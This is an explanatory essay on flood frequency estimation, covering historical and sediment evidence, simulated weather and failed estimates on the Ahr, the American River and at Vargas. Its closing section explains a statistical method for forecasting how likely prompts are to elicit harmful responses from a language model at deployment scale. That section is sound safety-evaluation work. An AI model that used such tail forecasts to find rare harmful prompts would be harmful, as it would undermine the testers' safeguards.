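The envelope also has no return period. An engineer can't tell from it whether a flood of that size has a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 100,000 annual chance, so it can't replace a growth curve for setting the height of a levee. Bertola and colleagues say it is too high for most flood defences, and recommend it for emergency planning and for testing the safety of very large dams. The envelope is not a physical limit, since about one megaflood in 22 exceeded it. For a fixed group of rivers, it can only rise as records get longer.

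## Adding evidence from before and beyond the gauge record

Pooling uses records from other rivers, but evidence of a river's own earlier floods often survives. People carved marks on bridges to show how high the water came, and newspapers and diaries described the damage. Large floods also scar trees and deposit beds of sand and gravel. With this evidence, hydrologists can extend a 50-year gauge record by centuries. They can also extend it artificially by simulating thousands of years of weather.

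A flood mark records a water level, which the analyst must convert into a flow. Residents of Carlisle, in north-west England, have marked floods on the Eden Bridge since 1815, and Parkes and Demeritt used those marks to extend the city's gauge record in *Defining the hundred year flood* (2016). In December 1856, the water at the bridge reached 14.19 metres above sea level. Parkes and Demeritt subtracted 1.1 metres to estimate the level at the modern gauge, then used that gauge's relation between level and flow to estimate a flow of about 1,150 cubic metres per second.

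### The perception threshold and the likelihood

People don't carve marks for small floods, so analysts set a perception threshold, the size above which they assume every past flood left a trace. Under this assumption, a year with no trace is still informative, because its largest flood must have been below the threshold.

Suppose a gauge has n annual peaks, x₁ to x_n, and that k floods exceeded the threshold S during the h years before it opened. The likelihood is the probability of all this evidence under a given curve:

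L = f(x₁) × … × f(x_n) × C(h,k) × F(S)^(h−k) × (1 − F(S))^k

F(S) is the probability that a year's largest flood stays below S, and f is the corresponding probability density. The first part is the ordinary likelihood for the gauged peaks. C(h,k) is the number of ways to choose k flood years out of h, and is the same for every curve. F(S)^(h−k) accounts for the years without a recorded flood, and (1 − F(S))^k for the years with one. If the analyst knows the sizes of the old floods, their densities replace the last factor. If the analyst knows only a range for a flood, its factor is F at the top of the range minus F at the bottom.

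In this example, 50 gauged peaks are spread exactly as a Gumbel curve with location 100 and scale 30 predicts, and two floods exceeded a threshold of 300 in the 200 years before the gauge. To keep the arithmetic short, the table holds the location and scale fixed and compares only three shapes. The last two rows assume the analyst considered the shapes equally likely before seeing any data, and their percentages are rounded.

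| | Shape 0 (Gumbel) | Shape 0.1 | Shape 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundred-year flood | 238 | 275 | 326 |
| Likelihood of the gauge record, relative to Gumbel | 1 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Floods above 300 expected in 200 years | 0.25 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Probability of exactly two | 2.5% | 22% | 23% |
| Probability of the shape, from the gauge alone | 57% | 35% | 9% |
| Probability of the shape, with the two old floods | 13% | 69% | 19% |

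From the gauge record alone, the Gumbel curve is the most likely, but two floods above 300 would be unlikely if the river followed that curve. With both kinds of evidence, a shape of 0.1 becomes the most likely. The probability-weighted average estimate of the hundred-year flood rises from 259 to 280.

The 198 years without a large flood matter as much as the two floods. Suppose the old floods measured 320 and 380. If they were added to the gauge record as two more years of data, making 52, the probability of the 0.2 shape would be 53%, because the calculation would treat two huge floods as having come in two years instead of 200. The correct calculation counts all 200 years, and knowing the two sizes then raises the probability of the 0.1 shape only from 69% to 73%.

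The answer depends heavily on the threshold. If it were 250 instead of 300, the Gumbel curve would still be the most probable after the same two floods, at 66%, and the average hundred-year flood would be 252. If it were 350, the Gumbel curve's probability would be about 1% and the average would be 299.

The estimate also depends on the length of the historical period. England and colleagues warn against starting it at the first known flood, which leaves out the quiet years before that flood and makes large floods look too frequent. One correction moves the start back by the average interval between floods above the threshold.

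In *Making better use of local data in flood frequency estimation* (2017), Dixon, Faulkner and colleagues drew on a simulation study to recommend maximum likelihood for combining historical and gauged floods in Britain. Their example was the River Wear at Durham, where six floods exceeded a threshold in 154 years. They wrote that analysts still rarely looked for evidence of historical floods, and they wanted hydrologists to spend more time in the field and less with computer models.

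### How the US procedure uses old floods

Bulletin 17C, the US federal procedure by England and colleagues, describes each year with two ranges. The first covers the possible sizes of that year's largest flood. The second covers the sizes that someone would have noticed and recorded, and its lower end is the perception threshold. For a normal gauged year, the first range is a single number. For a year without a recorded flood, the first range runs from zero to the perception threshold. The threshold can change from period to period, and it is usually higher further back in time because only the most destructive floods left evidence.

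The procedure then fits the log-Pearson curve with the Expected Moments Algorithm. The algorithm first fits the curve in the usual way to the floods with known sizes. It uses this curve to calculate the average size expected of the unmeasured floods, given that they stayed below the threshold. It then adds these expected values to the data and refits the curve, repeating these steps until the curve barely changes. Like the likelihood, the algorithm uses the quiet years as well as the floods.

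Evidence from before the gauge record can greatly change how we interpret a measured flood. The 1965 flood on Plum Creek in Colorado reached about 4,360 cubic metres per second, roughly 35 times the next largest in a gauge record of less than 50 years. England and colleagues report historical and geological evidence that it may have been the largest in over 900 years. They keep such floods in the analysis but assess them against the longer period.

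The absence of flood damage is also evidence. River terraces along the North Platte in Wyoming show that no flood has exceeded about 1,270 cubic metres per second in 7,000 years. If the river's flood risk was constant over that period, an analyst can be 95% confident that a flood of that size has a return period of at least about 2,300 years. A gauge would need thousands of years of records to provide the same evidence, but it is questionable to assume that the climate stayed constant for 7,000 years.

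### Small floods that distort the estimate of large ones

Very low annual peaks cause a different problem, because the federal method uses the logarithms of the peaks. The logarithm of a tiny flow is far below the rest, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. One dry year can make the data look strongly skewed towards low values, which bends the upper end of the fitted curve downwards.

The invented river with twenty peaks shows how large the effect can be. Its smallest peak was 115, and the federal method without regional skewness gave a hundred-year flood estimate of 381. Changing only that peak to 20 would lower the estimate to about 256, which is less than three of the floods in the record.

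England and colleagues call such small annual peaks potentially influential low floods. On Orestimba Creek in California, 12 of 82 years had no flow, and the peaks in 18 others were below about 22 cubic metres per second, while the floods that matter there are well over 100. In a dry year the ground may absorb most of the rain, so that year's peak is little help in estimating what happens in a great storm.

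An older test flagged a single value if it was too many standard deviations below the mean. Several low values could inflate the standard deviation so much that the test flagged none of them. *A generalized Grubbs-Beck test statistic for detecting multiple potentially influential low outliers* (2013) introduced the replacement, which also checks whether the second smallest, third smallest and later values are too low for the rest of the data. If one is too low, the analyst treats it and every smaller value as "less than" a cut-off, as with an unrecorded old flood. These years still count towards the length of the record, but their exact values no longer affect the curve. On the invented river, this would bring the estimate back close to 381.

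The procedure fits small floods less accurately in order to fit large ones better. That is sensible for designing a levee, but it doesn't answer Klemeš's objection, because the remaining moderate floods may also have different causes from the largest ones.

### How much history improves an estimate

Parkes and Demeritt combined 46 years of gauge data for Carlisle with 21 floods since 1800 that exceeded a threshold of about 900 cubic metres per second. They also allowed for errors in the gauge readings, the historical flows and the threshold. The table gives their estimates in cubic metres per second, with 95% intervals in brackets.

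| | Gauge alone, standard method | Gauge and historical floods |
|---|---|---|
| 100-year flood | 1,400 (1,056–1,983) | 1,341 (1,177–1,631) |
| 1,000-year flood | 1,876 (1,123–3,295) | 1,766 (1,405–2,588) |

Adding the historical floods makes the intervals about half as wide. The improvement comes from the floods rather than the new statistical method, since the new model without them gave a wider interval than the standard one.

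Even with two centuries of evidence, the estimate was sensitive to one new flood. In December 2015, about 1,690 cubic metres per second came down the river, more than in any flood in the data. The estimated return period of that flood was 665 years when the model was fitted without it, and 322 years, with a 95% interval from 84 to 3,920, when it was included. Including it also lowered the estimated return period of the previous record flood, in 2005, from 262 years to 150.

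In *A comprehensive uncertainty framework for historical flood frequency analysis*, Lucas, Lang and colleagues (2024) checked the gains from adding historical evidence against a much longer record. The Rhône at Beaucaire, in southern France, has measurements for every year from 1816 to 2020. They first analysed the river as if the gauge had opened in 1970 and the only earlier evidence was ten floods above 9,000 cubic metres per second. They then compared the results with those from all 205 years.

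The ten floods made the estimates noticeably more certain when the threshold was treated as known, but almost all of that benefit disappeared when it was treated as very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 2,000. Uncertainty about when the historical period began had much less effect, even when the starting date could lie anywhere within 500 years. Knowing the approximate size of each old flood, instead of only the number above the threshold, reduced the standard deviation of the 1,000-year estimate by about a quarter.

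Adding 13 real floods from 1500 to 1815 to the full gauge record reduced the uncertainty in the estimates of both the 100-year and 1,000-year floods by about 15%, with a realistic allowance for doubt about the threshold and the starting date. That is a small gain for three centuries of evidence, but the gauge record was already unusually long.

Most studies treat the threshold as exactly known, and Lucas and colleagues found that this makes their results look too certain. The Rhône's threshold was imprecise because the 13 floods came from a historical database that selected them by the damage they caused. Damage depends on where people have built and how well they are protected, as well as on flow. Of 14 floods between 1816 and 2000 given the same classification, five were below 9,000 cubic metres per second.

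The historical list may also be incomplete. It averages one flood every 24 years, while the gauge record averages one above the threshold every 15 years. If the true rate had stayed the same, chance would produce a shortage at least this large about 13% of the time, so the difference doesn't prove that floods are missing. But fitting the model gave a higher threshold and a later starting date than the historians had proposed, as would happen if floods were missing.

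### Is it still the same river?

Critics of historical evidence object that a river may have changed so much since an old flood that it is effectively a different river. At Carlisle, for example, the Eden had two branches until the early nineteenth century, when people filled in the southern one. A second set of bridge arches carried floodwater until 1969, when an embankment replaced them. The city also built and raised flood defences several times. These works confined the water, so the same flow would probably reach a higher level today. Applying the modern relation between level and flow to an old flood mark would then underestimate the old flood.

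Parkes and Demeritt replied by estimating the size of the error. When they simulated the 2005 flood on a digital map of the city with the later defences removed and the old arches restored, the water at the bridge was about 30 centimetres lower. They raised the old flood levels by that amount, which added 93 to 101 cubic metres per second to each flow. For a flood in 1809, before the main changes to the channel, they used only a broad range. The hundred-year estimate was more sensitive to the 30-centimetre correction than to any other setting they tested.

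This is a good reply for changes that an engineer can reconstruct, but a weaker one for changes in climate. On the Rhône, Lucas and colleagues found no statistically significant trend or sudden shift in the gauged floods, and the combined record from 1500 to 2020 was consistent with a constant rate. But with only 27 floods above the threshold in five centuries, such a test could miss a substantial change.

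An analyst who leaves out floods from before the gauge record must still assume that the next few decades will resemble the gauged ones. Including the older floods extends that assumption over a longer period but reduces the sampling error, which is often the bigger problem when the record is short. Older floods therefore seem most worth including when the gauge record is short and the channel's history is well documented.

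### Floods recorded in sediment

Sediments can extend the record beyond written history. In rocky canyons, floods leave fine material in sheltered places, and the height of these deposits gives a minimum water level. The canyon's shape changes slowly, so hydrologists can convert that level into a fairly precise flow.

Rivers on broad plains move around too much for this. *Improvements to Flood Frequency Analysis on Alluvial Rivers Using Paleoflood Data* (Reinders and Muñoz, 2021) describes a method that uses oxbow lakes, which are abandoned river bends. Larger floods carry coarser grains into these lakes. Researchers relate the grain size of recent layers to measured floods, then apply that relation to older layers to estimate earlier floods. The resulting flow estimates have errors of 10% to 30%, but one lake can record more than 20 floods over several centuries.

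Reinders and Muñoz used simulations to test such sediment records. Adding many old floods, up to 50, improved the estimate of the shape parameter, but large errors in the flows assigned to those floods could make the estimates less accurate.

On the River Ahr in western Germany, official estimates before the 2021 flood relied on gauge records that began only in the second half of the twentieth century. *Reconstructing peak discharges of historic floods of the river Ahr, Germany* (Roggenkamp and Herget, 2014) had already used flood marks and photographs to estimate the flows of earlier floods, going back to 1804. According to idw's press release *Sediments of the Ahr river show recurring high-magnitude flood events*, a 2026 study led by Leipzig University found floodplain deposits from the floods of 2021, 1910 and 1804, and from a previously unknown flood near the end of the fifth century.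 The researchers judged from the sediments that all four were similarly intense.

Four floods in about 1,530 years average one every 380 years or so, but this is only a rough guide because three of the four came after 1800. If the rate had been constant and every deposit had survived, the chance of so many falling in the last two centuries would be about 1%. Large floods may have become more frequent, or some older deposits may have washed away or not yet been found. If deposits are missing, the true average interval is shorter than 380 years.

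The study found no trace of small or moderate floods in the floodplain, so the perception threshold is high. It also found no clear link between the large floods and the region's climate history, though the documented ones tended to come in summer. The sediments are strong evidence that the 2021 flood was not unique, but much weaker evidence about its exact return period.

### Simulating thousands of years of weather

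Analysts can also lengthen the record by simulating the weather. A computer model generates thousands of years of storms, and a second model converts the rain and snowmelt into river flow. With 10,000 simulated years, the analyst can find the 1,000-year flood almost by counting, since about ten of those years should have a larger flood.

Physical weather models take a lot of computing power, which limits how many years researchers can simulate. Machine-learned emulators need much less because they learn from past weather data how the atmosphere changes from one step to the next. Berkeley Lab's *Using Machine Learning-based Weather Model Emulators to Quantify Weather Extremes* (2026) describes work by Paciorek and Cooley with ACE2, an emulator trained on ERA5, which is a reconstruction of global weather since 1940. They analysed 10,560 simulated years for the contiguous United States and estimated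 the rainfall expected once in 1,000 years and once in 100,000 years.

The second target still needs a fitted curve, but the extrapolation ratio is only about 9.5, compared with 2,000 from a 50-year record. Paciorek and Cooley found that they had to restrict the fit to rainfall values above a sufficiently high threshold. With enough simulated years, they could discard nearly all the data and still have many extreme storms left. The results also held when extremes varied by season and storm type, which reduces the concern about mixed populations, at least for storms the emulator can produce.

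All of this depends on the emulator mimicking real weather well, which Berkeley Lab calls the "critical assumption." Simulating more years reduces sampling error but doesn't correct the simulator's own errors. Suppose a river's floods follow a Gumbel curve with location 100 and scale 30, and a simulator makes every flood 10% too small. With enough simulated years, its estimate of the 1,000-year flood will settle at 276 instead of the true 307. The real river exceeds 276 about once in 360 years.

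An emulator trained on less than a century of weather has few examples of storms as rare as the ones it must simulate. It can partly make up for this by learning from other places, because a storm that comes once in 1,000 years at one place will have happened somewhere in the world during that time. This resembles pooling, and works only if the same physics applies in both places. Researchers can compare the emulator's ordinary storms with real ones, but no record is long enough to check its 100,000-year rainfall.

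Estimating floods adds another source of error, because the model that converts rain into flow must be used in conditions wetter than any it was calibrated on. England and colleagues warn that if analysts ignore the models' errors, their flood estimates can be too low or too high, and can vary too little. They call for calibrating the models against extreme floods and fully analyzing the uncertainty.

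Researchers can also focus computing effort on rare events. A National Academies report on extreme rainfall suggested "ensemble boosting", which restarts a simulation with small changes shortly before a severe storm to produce more storms like it. Importance sampling, which researchers have also applied to language models, makes rare events more common in the sample and then corrects the probabilities to account for this. Both methods save computing time, but neither can produce a kind of storm that the simulator cannot generate.

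## Flood estimates that failed, and why

In July 2021 the Ahr, a small river in western Germany, flooded and killed 134 people in its valley. The gauge at Altenahr had never measured more than 236 cubic metres per second. The flood destroyed the gauge before the peak, so hydrologists estimated the peak flow from flood marks, at first putting it between 1,000 and 1,200 cubic metres per second.

### The Ahr with and without its history

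Vorogushyn, Apel and colleagues (2022), in *Analyse der Hochwassergefährdung im Ahrtal unter Berücksichtigung historischer Hochwasser*, estimated the return period of the 2021 flood. They assumed a peak of 1,090, the same as Roggenkamp and Herget's estimate for the flood of 1804, and fitted a GEV curve to the 74 annual peaks from 1946 to 2019. The curve matched those peaks very well and gave the 2021 flood a return period of more than 100 million years.

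They repeated the analysis with five older floods, from 1804, 1888, 1910, 1918 and 1920, whose estimated flows ranged from 170 to 1,090 cubic metres per second. To combine these with the gauge data, they generated 10,000 artificial records of 228 to 260 years each. Every record included the five floods, with sizes drawn from their margins of error. They filled the other years before the gauge opened with ordinary peaks drawn at random from the gauged ones. Neither analysis used the 2021 flood. The table gives flows in the same units, with 90% intervals in brackets.

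| | Gauge record alone | With five older floods |
|---|---|---|
| Shape parameter | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 100-year flood | 227 | 315 (269–365) |
| 1,000-year flood | 322 | 609 (465–795) |
| Return period of a flood of 1,090 | over 100 million years | 8,663 years (2,645–58,731) |

Including the older floods raised the estimate of the hundred-year flood by 39%. Simulations with 74 years of data suggest that an error of this size is to be expected. The estimate of the thousand-year flood nearly doubled, and the estimated return period of the 2021 flood fell by a factor of more than 10,000.

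*A multi-disciplinary analysis of the exceptional flood event of July 2021* (Ludwig, Ehmele and colleagues, 2023) calls the 100-million-year figure "very unrealistic". The figure is also a best estimate, with a margin of error so large that an analyst who quoted it would not have called the flood impossible. With 74 years of data, the standard error of the shape parameter is about 0.09. Raising the shape by two standard errors, from 0.06 to 0.23, with the location and scale unchanged, would cut the return period to about 14,000 years.

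The state's official map of extreme flooding used a flow 1.26 times the hundred-year flood. Estimated from the gauge record alone, that flow is 286 cubic metres per second and has a return period of 419 years. The official estimates left out the floods of 1804 and 1910, which were both far larger. The map showed fairly little danger to built-up areas in the town of Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, where more than half of the valley's dead had lived.

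When Vorogushyn and colleagues simulated a flood with the 1804 peak flow, it covered nearly the same area as the 2021 flood. The 2021 flood spread a little further, partly because debris blocked the bridges. They recommend drawing the largest well-documented historical flood on official maps, whatever its estimated return period. They also say nobody can know whether a better map would have saved lives, since that depended on what local officials decided during the night.

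### Two kinds of flood in one record

Even the curve that includes the older floods fits the largest ones badly. The floods of 1804 and 1910 lie outside its 90% interval. If a flood of 1,090 came once in 8,663 years, the chance of two or more in 218 years would be about 1 in 3,000. This calculation overstates the problem somewhat, because the 218 years were chosen to begin with one such flood and end with the other.

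Bad luck alone may explain what happened on the Ahr, but Vorogushyn and colleagues suspect a mixed population, because the largest floods came in summer while most of the annual peaks came in winter. The floods of 1804, 1888, 1910 and 2021 were all in June or July, as was the largest flood the gauge had measured before 2021. A rare weather pattern may cause these summer floods, or rain from summer storms may run off the ground differently from winter rain.

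A mixed population changes the calculation as follows. Let F₁(x) be the probability that a year's largest ordinary flood stays below x. Suppose that a second kind of flood occurs in a fraction p of years, and that G(x) is the probability that such a flood stays below x. If the two kinds are independent, the year's largest flood stays below x with probability

F(x) = F₁(x) × [1 − p(1 − G(x))]

In an invented example, ordinary floods follow the curve fitted to the Altenahr gauge, with a location of about 73, a scale of 29 and a shape of 0.06. The second kind of flood comes once a century on average, with sizes spread evenly between 200 and 1,200 cubic metres per second.

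| Flow | Return period, ordinary floods only | Return period, both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 227 | 100 years | 51 years |
| 322 | 1,000 years | 102 years |
| 500 | about 37,000 years | 142 years |
| 1,090 | over 100 million years | about 900 years |

The flood estimated from the gauge record to be the thousand-year flood is actually the hundred-year flood. For larger floods, the return period depends almost entirely on the second kind of flood rather than the ordinary kind.

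If floods of the second kind have a 1% chance of occurring each year, the chance that a 74-year record contains none is 0.99^74, or 48%. All 74 peaks in such a record come from F₁, and a curve that fits them perfectly is no evidence against a second kind. The likelihood of the record is the ordinary likelihood multiplied by (1 − p)^74, whatever G is, so the record gives no information about how large floods of the second kind would be. At 95% confidence, the analyst can rule out a second kind only if it occurs more often than about once in 25 years.

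If the record contains a flood of the second kind, it probably contains only one. That flood will look like an outlier, and analysts have often discarded outliers or left rivers with outliers out of their comparisons, as the US interagency group did in the 1960s.

One remedy is to fit separate curves to summer and winter floods and multiply the two probabilities. This stops the many winter floods from determining the shape of the summer tail. Vorogushyn and colleagues suggest it as future work for the Ahr and note that each season's record must be long enough. The method would help only if the summers since 1946 included some floods of the dangerous kind. Otherwise the evidence has to come from older floods or other rivers.

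### The American River after 1950

Engineers estimating floods on the American River in California separated the two main kinds, fitting their curves to winter rain floods and leaving out spring snowmelt, which causes only minor flooding there. Their estimates still failed because the rain floods after 1950 were much larger than those before.

Folsom Dam stands about 20 miles upstream of Sacramento. As Sullivan (2019) recounts in *The Uneasy Relationship between Folsom Dam and the City of Sacramento*, the US Army Corps of Engineers designed it from records that ended before 1950. The designers planned for an inflow of about 9,600 cubic metres per second, which they believed to be the 500-year flood. They planned to release about 3,300 cubic metres per second, which the levees downstream could carry. They had about 45 years of gauge data, so the extrapolation ratio (return period divided by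 record length) was about 11. A new record flood came in 1955, just after the Corps finished the dam, and four more have followed. Based on data from 1905 to 2015, the release planned for the 500-year flood corresponds to the 50-year flood.

The National Research Council's *Improving American River Flood Frequency Analyses* (1999) reports that seven annual floods since 1950 were at least as large as any measured before then. If flood risk had stayed constant from 1905 to 1997, the chance that the seven largest floods would all fall in the last 47 years would be about 0.7%. This is strong evidence that the risk changed, but it is weaker than that figure suggests because people chose 1950 as the dividing line after seeing the data.

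The Council's committee checked whether the change came from how engineers corrected the flows for water held back in reservoirs. It found that three-day rainfall over the basin correlated strongly with three-day flow (0.88), so the change seems to be in the weather. Total rainfall had barely risen, but it varied more from year to year. At Tahoe City, just across the mountains, only one of the 41 winters up to 1950 brought more than 40 inches of rain and snow, compared with 11 of the next 48.

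After big floods in 1986 and 1997, the US Army Corps of Engineers recalculated the hundred-year flood. The result implied that Sacramento's levees no longer protected the city against it, which led to building restrictions. The Corps then asked the National Research Council for an independent estimate. The table gives three-day average flows in cubic metres per second. By this measure, the 1986 and 1997 floods were about 4,700 and 4,650.

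| Analysis | Evidence | 100-year flood |
|---|---|---|
| Corps, 1998 | Gauge from 1905, adjusted for expected probability | 6,090 |
| Corps method without that adjustment | Gauge from 1905 | 5,790 |
| Council's recommendation | Gauge, and historical floods from 1848 | 5,240 |
| Council's trial with geological evidence | As above, and about 2,350 earlier years without a very large flood | 3,620 |

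The committee rejected the last estimate. Its curve ran well below the measured floods and implied that the floods of 1986 and 1997, only eleven years apart, were both rarer than the 200-year flood. Older evidence from the American River suggested that large floods had been less common in the past, but the committee doubted that the climate had stayed the same for thousands of years. On the Ahr, by contrast, older evidence corrected a gauge record that contained too few large floods.

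Data from neighbouring rivers didn't help much either. The committee averaged the skewness of seven rivers in the Sierra Nevada, but their annual floods had an average correlation of 0.89, so the averaged skewness had a standard error of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a single river. Seven independent rivers would have reduced it to about 0.09.

The recommended estimate of 5,240 had a 90% interval from 3,710 to 7,280, so the Corps' figure was well within it. The difference still mattered, because the lower estimate might have taken parts of the city out of the official flood plain and ended the building restrictions there. The National Research Council said the evidence for keeping those areas in was about equal to the evidence for taking them out. It urged the authorities to consider that unnecessary building restrictions would do far less harm than a long delay in protecting the city. This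 seems the right way to use such an estimate, since the statistics could not settle whether the houses were in the flood plain.

### The Vargas rainfall of 1999

In December 1999, more than 410 millimetres of rain fell in one day on the coast of Vargas, in northern Venezuela. *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling* (Coles and Pericchi, 2003) reports that this was almost three times the previous record and that the resulting disaster killed an estimated 30,000 people. Earlier analyses of rainfall there had given no particular cause for concern.

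Coles and Pericchi reanalysed the data from before the 1999 storm. They let the data determine the shape of the tail, allowed for uncertainty in the fitted parameters, used daily rainfall as well as yearly maxima, and allowed the tail to differ between two seasons. The table shows the estimated return period of 410 millimetres in a day after each successive change.

| Method | Return period |
|---|---|
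| Gumbel curve, best-fitting parameters | 17.6 million years |
| GEV curve, best-fitting parameters | 4,280 years |
| GEV curve, averaged over plausible parameters | 660 years |
| The same, using daily rainfall | 260 years |
| The same, with two seasons | 130 years |

Dropping the Gumbel assumption shortens the return period by a factor of about 4,000, and the other three changes together shorten it by a factor of about 33. The averaging step is the expected-probability adjustment in another form. The last step accounts for a mixed population, much as separating summer and winter floods would on the Ahr.

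With a return period of 130 years, the chance of at least one such day in 50 years is about one in three. Coles and Pericchi conclude that the storm was much more plausible than the earlier analyses had indicated, and that designs based on a better analysis might have reduced the harm.

Their reanalysis makes a convincing case against the Gumbel curve, whose estimate of 17.6 million years depended on an assumption that a few decades of rainfall could not test. The figure of 130 years is less convincing, because Coles and Pericchi knew how large the storm had been when they chose their method. Someone working in 1998 might reasonably have stopped at 4,280 or 660 years. Even 660 years would have been a useful warning, since it means about a 7% chance of such a storm in 50 years.

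The rain also broke the measuring equipment, so although the storm lasted three days, there is no reading for the day after the record was set. The Ahr gauge failed in the same way. An analyst who treats such gaps as ordinary missing data will underestimate the tail, because the largest events are the most likely to be missing.

### The dispute over stationarity

After floods like these, people often conclude that the climate has changed and the old statistics no longer apply. *Stationarity Is Dead* (Milly and colleagues, *Science*, 2008) argued that human influence on the climate was changing the averages and extremes of rainfall and river flow, and that water planners should no longer assume an unchanging distribution by default. It recommended probability models whose parameters change over time.

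The physical argument that warming worsens floods is strong. Ludwig and colleagues simulated the 2021 storm in a climate two degrees warmer and found that it brought 18% more rain and raised the flood peak at Altenahr by 39%. They also cite an estimate that the warming so far had made such a storm between 1.2 and 9 times as likely.

Critics reply that a trend fitted to a short record can add more error than it removes. The river from the earlier examples, with location 100, scale 30 and 50 years of data, shows why. If an analyst fits a Gumbel curve whose location can rise or fall steadily, the standard error of the slope is about

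σ√(12/n³) = 30 × √(12/125,000) = 0.29

cubic metres per second per year. Over the whole record, this adds up to about 15, or one-eighth of the river's average annual flood. Even if nothing has changed, roughly one record in three will show an apparent rise or fall of at least that much. The error also grows when the analyst extends the trend. The standard error of the hundred-year flood is 17 without a trend. For a date 30 years after the record ends, it is about 23 with one.

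Ignoring a real trend also causes error. This error equals the error from fitting a trend when the true slope equals its standard error, so on this river the trend model does better on average only if the typical flood has changed by more than about an eighth in 50 years. A longer record quickly reduces this threshold. With 100 years of data, the same slope would have a standard error of about 0.10.

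In *Predicting Nonstationary Flood Frequencies*, Luke, Vrugt and colleagues (2017) tested whether accounting for trends improves flood predictions. They fitted curves with and without a trend to the first half of each of 1,250 American flood records and used them to predict the second half. Curves without a trend did better overall, and extending the trend into the future was rarely the best choice. But for rivers whose basins people had physically altered, for example by building on them, the best predictions came from using the trend to bring the estimate up to date and then holding it constant.

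The American River shows how hard it can be to choose which years of a record to use, even when the floods have clearly changed. The National Research Council could not tell whether the large floods after 1950 came from human influence or from a slow natural swing in the Pacific climate. A human cause would probably persist or grow, while a natural swing could reverse, as one did in eastern Australia in the 1970s. Using only the years since 1950 would have excluded the calm early period but raised the sampling error by about 40%. The committee kept the traditional method and the full record, and warned that the result was likely to be significantly wrong over any particular period. It suggested more cautious designs, and measures that the city could adapt later.

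But a change in climate explains only part of these failures. Even if it made the Ahr flood nine times as likely, a return period of 100 million years would fall only to 11 million. The seasonal analysis for Vargas gave a return period of 130 years without including any long-term trend. *A Fully Probabilistic Approach to Extreme Rainfall Modeling*, a paper based on the same Venezuelan data, warns that it is too easy to blame global trends when the statistical methods ignored much of the uncertainty. The Ahr and Vargas cases support this, and the American River is the only one of the three where a change over time was the main problem.

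### Disasters selected after the event

Analysts studied the Ahr and Vargas because disasters had happened there, and nobody picked any of the three places in advance. A collection of disasters will contain failed estimates even if hydrologists' methods are excellent. Among 10,000 independent gauges with perfectly accurate estimates, about 100 would record a hundred-year flood in an average year, about ten a thousand-year flood, and about one a 10,000-year flood. People living near any of those gauges might think the estimate had failed.

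Selecting extreme cases from a large collection can explain a flood with an estimated return period of 8,663 years, but not one of 100 million years. The European collection that Bertola and colleagues used has roughly 410,000 station-years. If these were independent, we would expect nearly 50 floods at least as rare as the 8,663-year flood, but only 0.004 as rare as the 100-million-year flood. The gauge-only curve for the Ahr, which gave the 100-million-year estimate, was therefore wrong even if the flood was chosen because it was extreme. The same reasoning counts against the Gumbel curve for Vargas, since 10,000 rain gauges running for 50 years would have only about a 3% chance of recording a 17.6-million-year storm.

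The test cannot show whether the corrected estimates are right. The Ahr drew attention because it flooded, so a true return period of either 900 or 8,663 years would be unsurprising. Leaving the disaster out of the fit, as both reanalyses did, removes one source of bias, but hindsight still influences the choice of method, because after a catastrophe any change that shortens the return period looks like an improvement. A fairer test would apply the same changes to many rivers and rain gauges that had no disaster and count how often the new estimates were too high.

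Estimates that are too high also attract much less attention, since an oversized levee wastes money but doesn't drown anyone. The National Academies' *Summary and Recommendations* on the American River gives a rare example. Its recommended curve assigned a return period of only about 1,500 years to one official estimate of the largest flood physically possible there. The committee then fitted a separate curve to rainfall, which revealed a problem that the river's disasters would not have shown. The two curves eventually crossed, implying that more water would run down the river than had fallen on the basin. The committee concluded that the true curve probably flattens for very rare floods, and it would not vouch for its own curve beyond the 200-year level.

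Case studies are useful for showing how an estimate can fail. A single well-documented river is enough to show that an estimate can fit 74 years of data closely and still be wrong by several orders of magnitude. But case studies don't show how often this happens. The best evidence on that still comes from tests such as Beard's, which used gauges chosen without regard to whether a disaster had occurred there. The best methods in those tests made serious errors, but they were far smaller than the error on the Ahr.

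## Experiments in forecasting rare failures of language models

Beard's test depended on flood records that had taken decades to accumulate. Researchers studying a language model can instead generate 100,000 prompts by computer, make a forecast from 1,000 of them and check it against the rest. Anthropic ran tests of this kind for a paper published in February 2025, using a procedure it named the Gumbel-tail method.

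### The Gumbel-tail method

A language model picks each word at random according to a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. A tester therefore learns little from a single refusal. The method instead uses the elicitation probability p, the probability that a single sampled response to a given prompt shows a specified behaviour. Two prompts that have so far produced only refusals may have very different elicitation probabilities, such as one in a thousand and one in a billion.

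The evaluation set takes the place of the flood record, with one elicitation probability for each prompt instead of one peak flow for each year. The researcher starts by converting each probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

With natural logarithms, a probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in a hundred has −1.53, and one half has 0.37. The scores spread out tiny probabilities that would otherwise bunch together near zero. Any forecast score also converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. Hydrologists use the same double logarithm in the Gumbel reduced variate, but to measure how rare a flood is rather than how risky a prompt is.

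The researcher then ranks the scores and gives the i-th highest of m a survival probability of i/m, the estimated share of prompts that score at least as high. This is the oldest plotting-position rule turned upside down. Through the ten highest scores, the researcher fits a straight line by least squares:

log S = aψ + b

S is the survival probability, and the slope a is negative. In a deployment set of n prompts, the riskiest prompt should be roughly a one-in-n case, so the researcher sets S to 1/n and solves for the score:

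ψ_n = −(log n + b)/a

The forecast probability is then exp(−exp(−ψ_n)).

In this invented example, the evaluation set has 1,000 prompts and the fitted line has a slope of −8.0 and an intercept of −27.9. The first two rows are within the range of the data, and the last two are forecasts.

| Number of prompts, n | Score at the one-in-n level | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.91 | 1 in 100 million |
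| 1,000 | −2.63 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | −2.34 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | −2.05 | 1 in 2,400 |

Each tenfold increase in n adds 0.29 to the score. None of the 1,000 prompts is likely to produce the behaviour when tested once, but the line predicts that a set of 100,000 would include a far riskier prompt.

Fitting only the ten highest scores stops ordinary prompts from influencing the tail, much as the US federal flood procedure stops very small floods from bending the curve. But ten points give only a rough estimate of the slope. By a standard large-sample formula, the slope's standard error is about 45% of its value (the square root of 2/10). If the steps in the example were 45% smaller or larger, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 1 in 24,000 or 1 in 400, respectively. Anthropic acknowledges that the forecasts are sensitive to the particular evaluation set and leaves estimating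 margins of error to later work.

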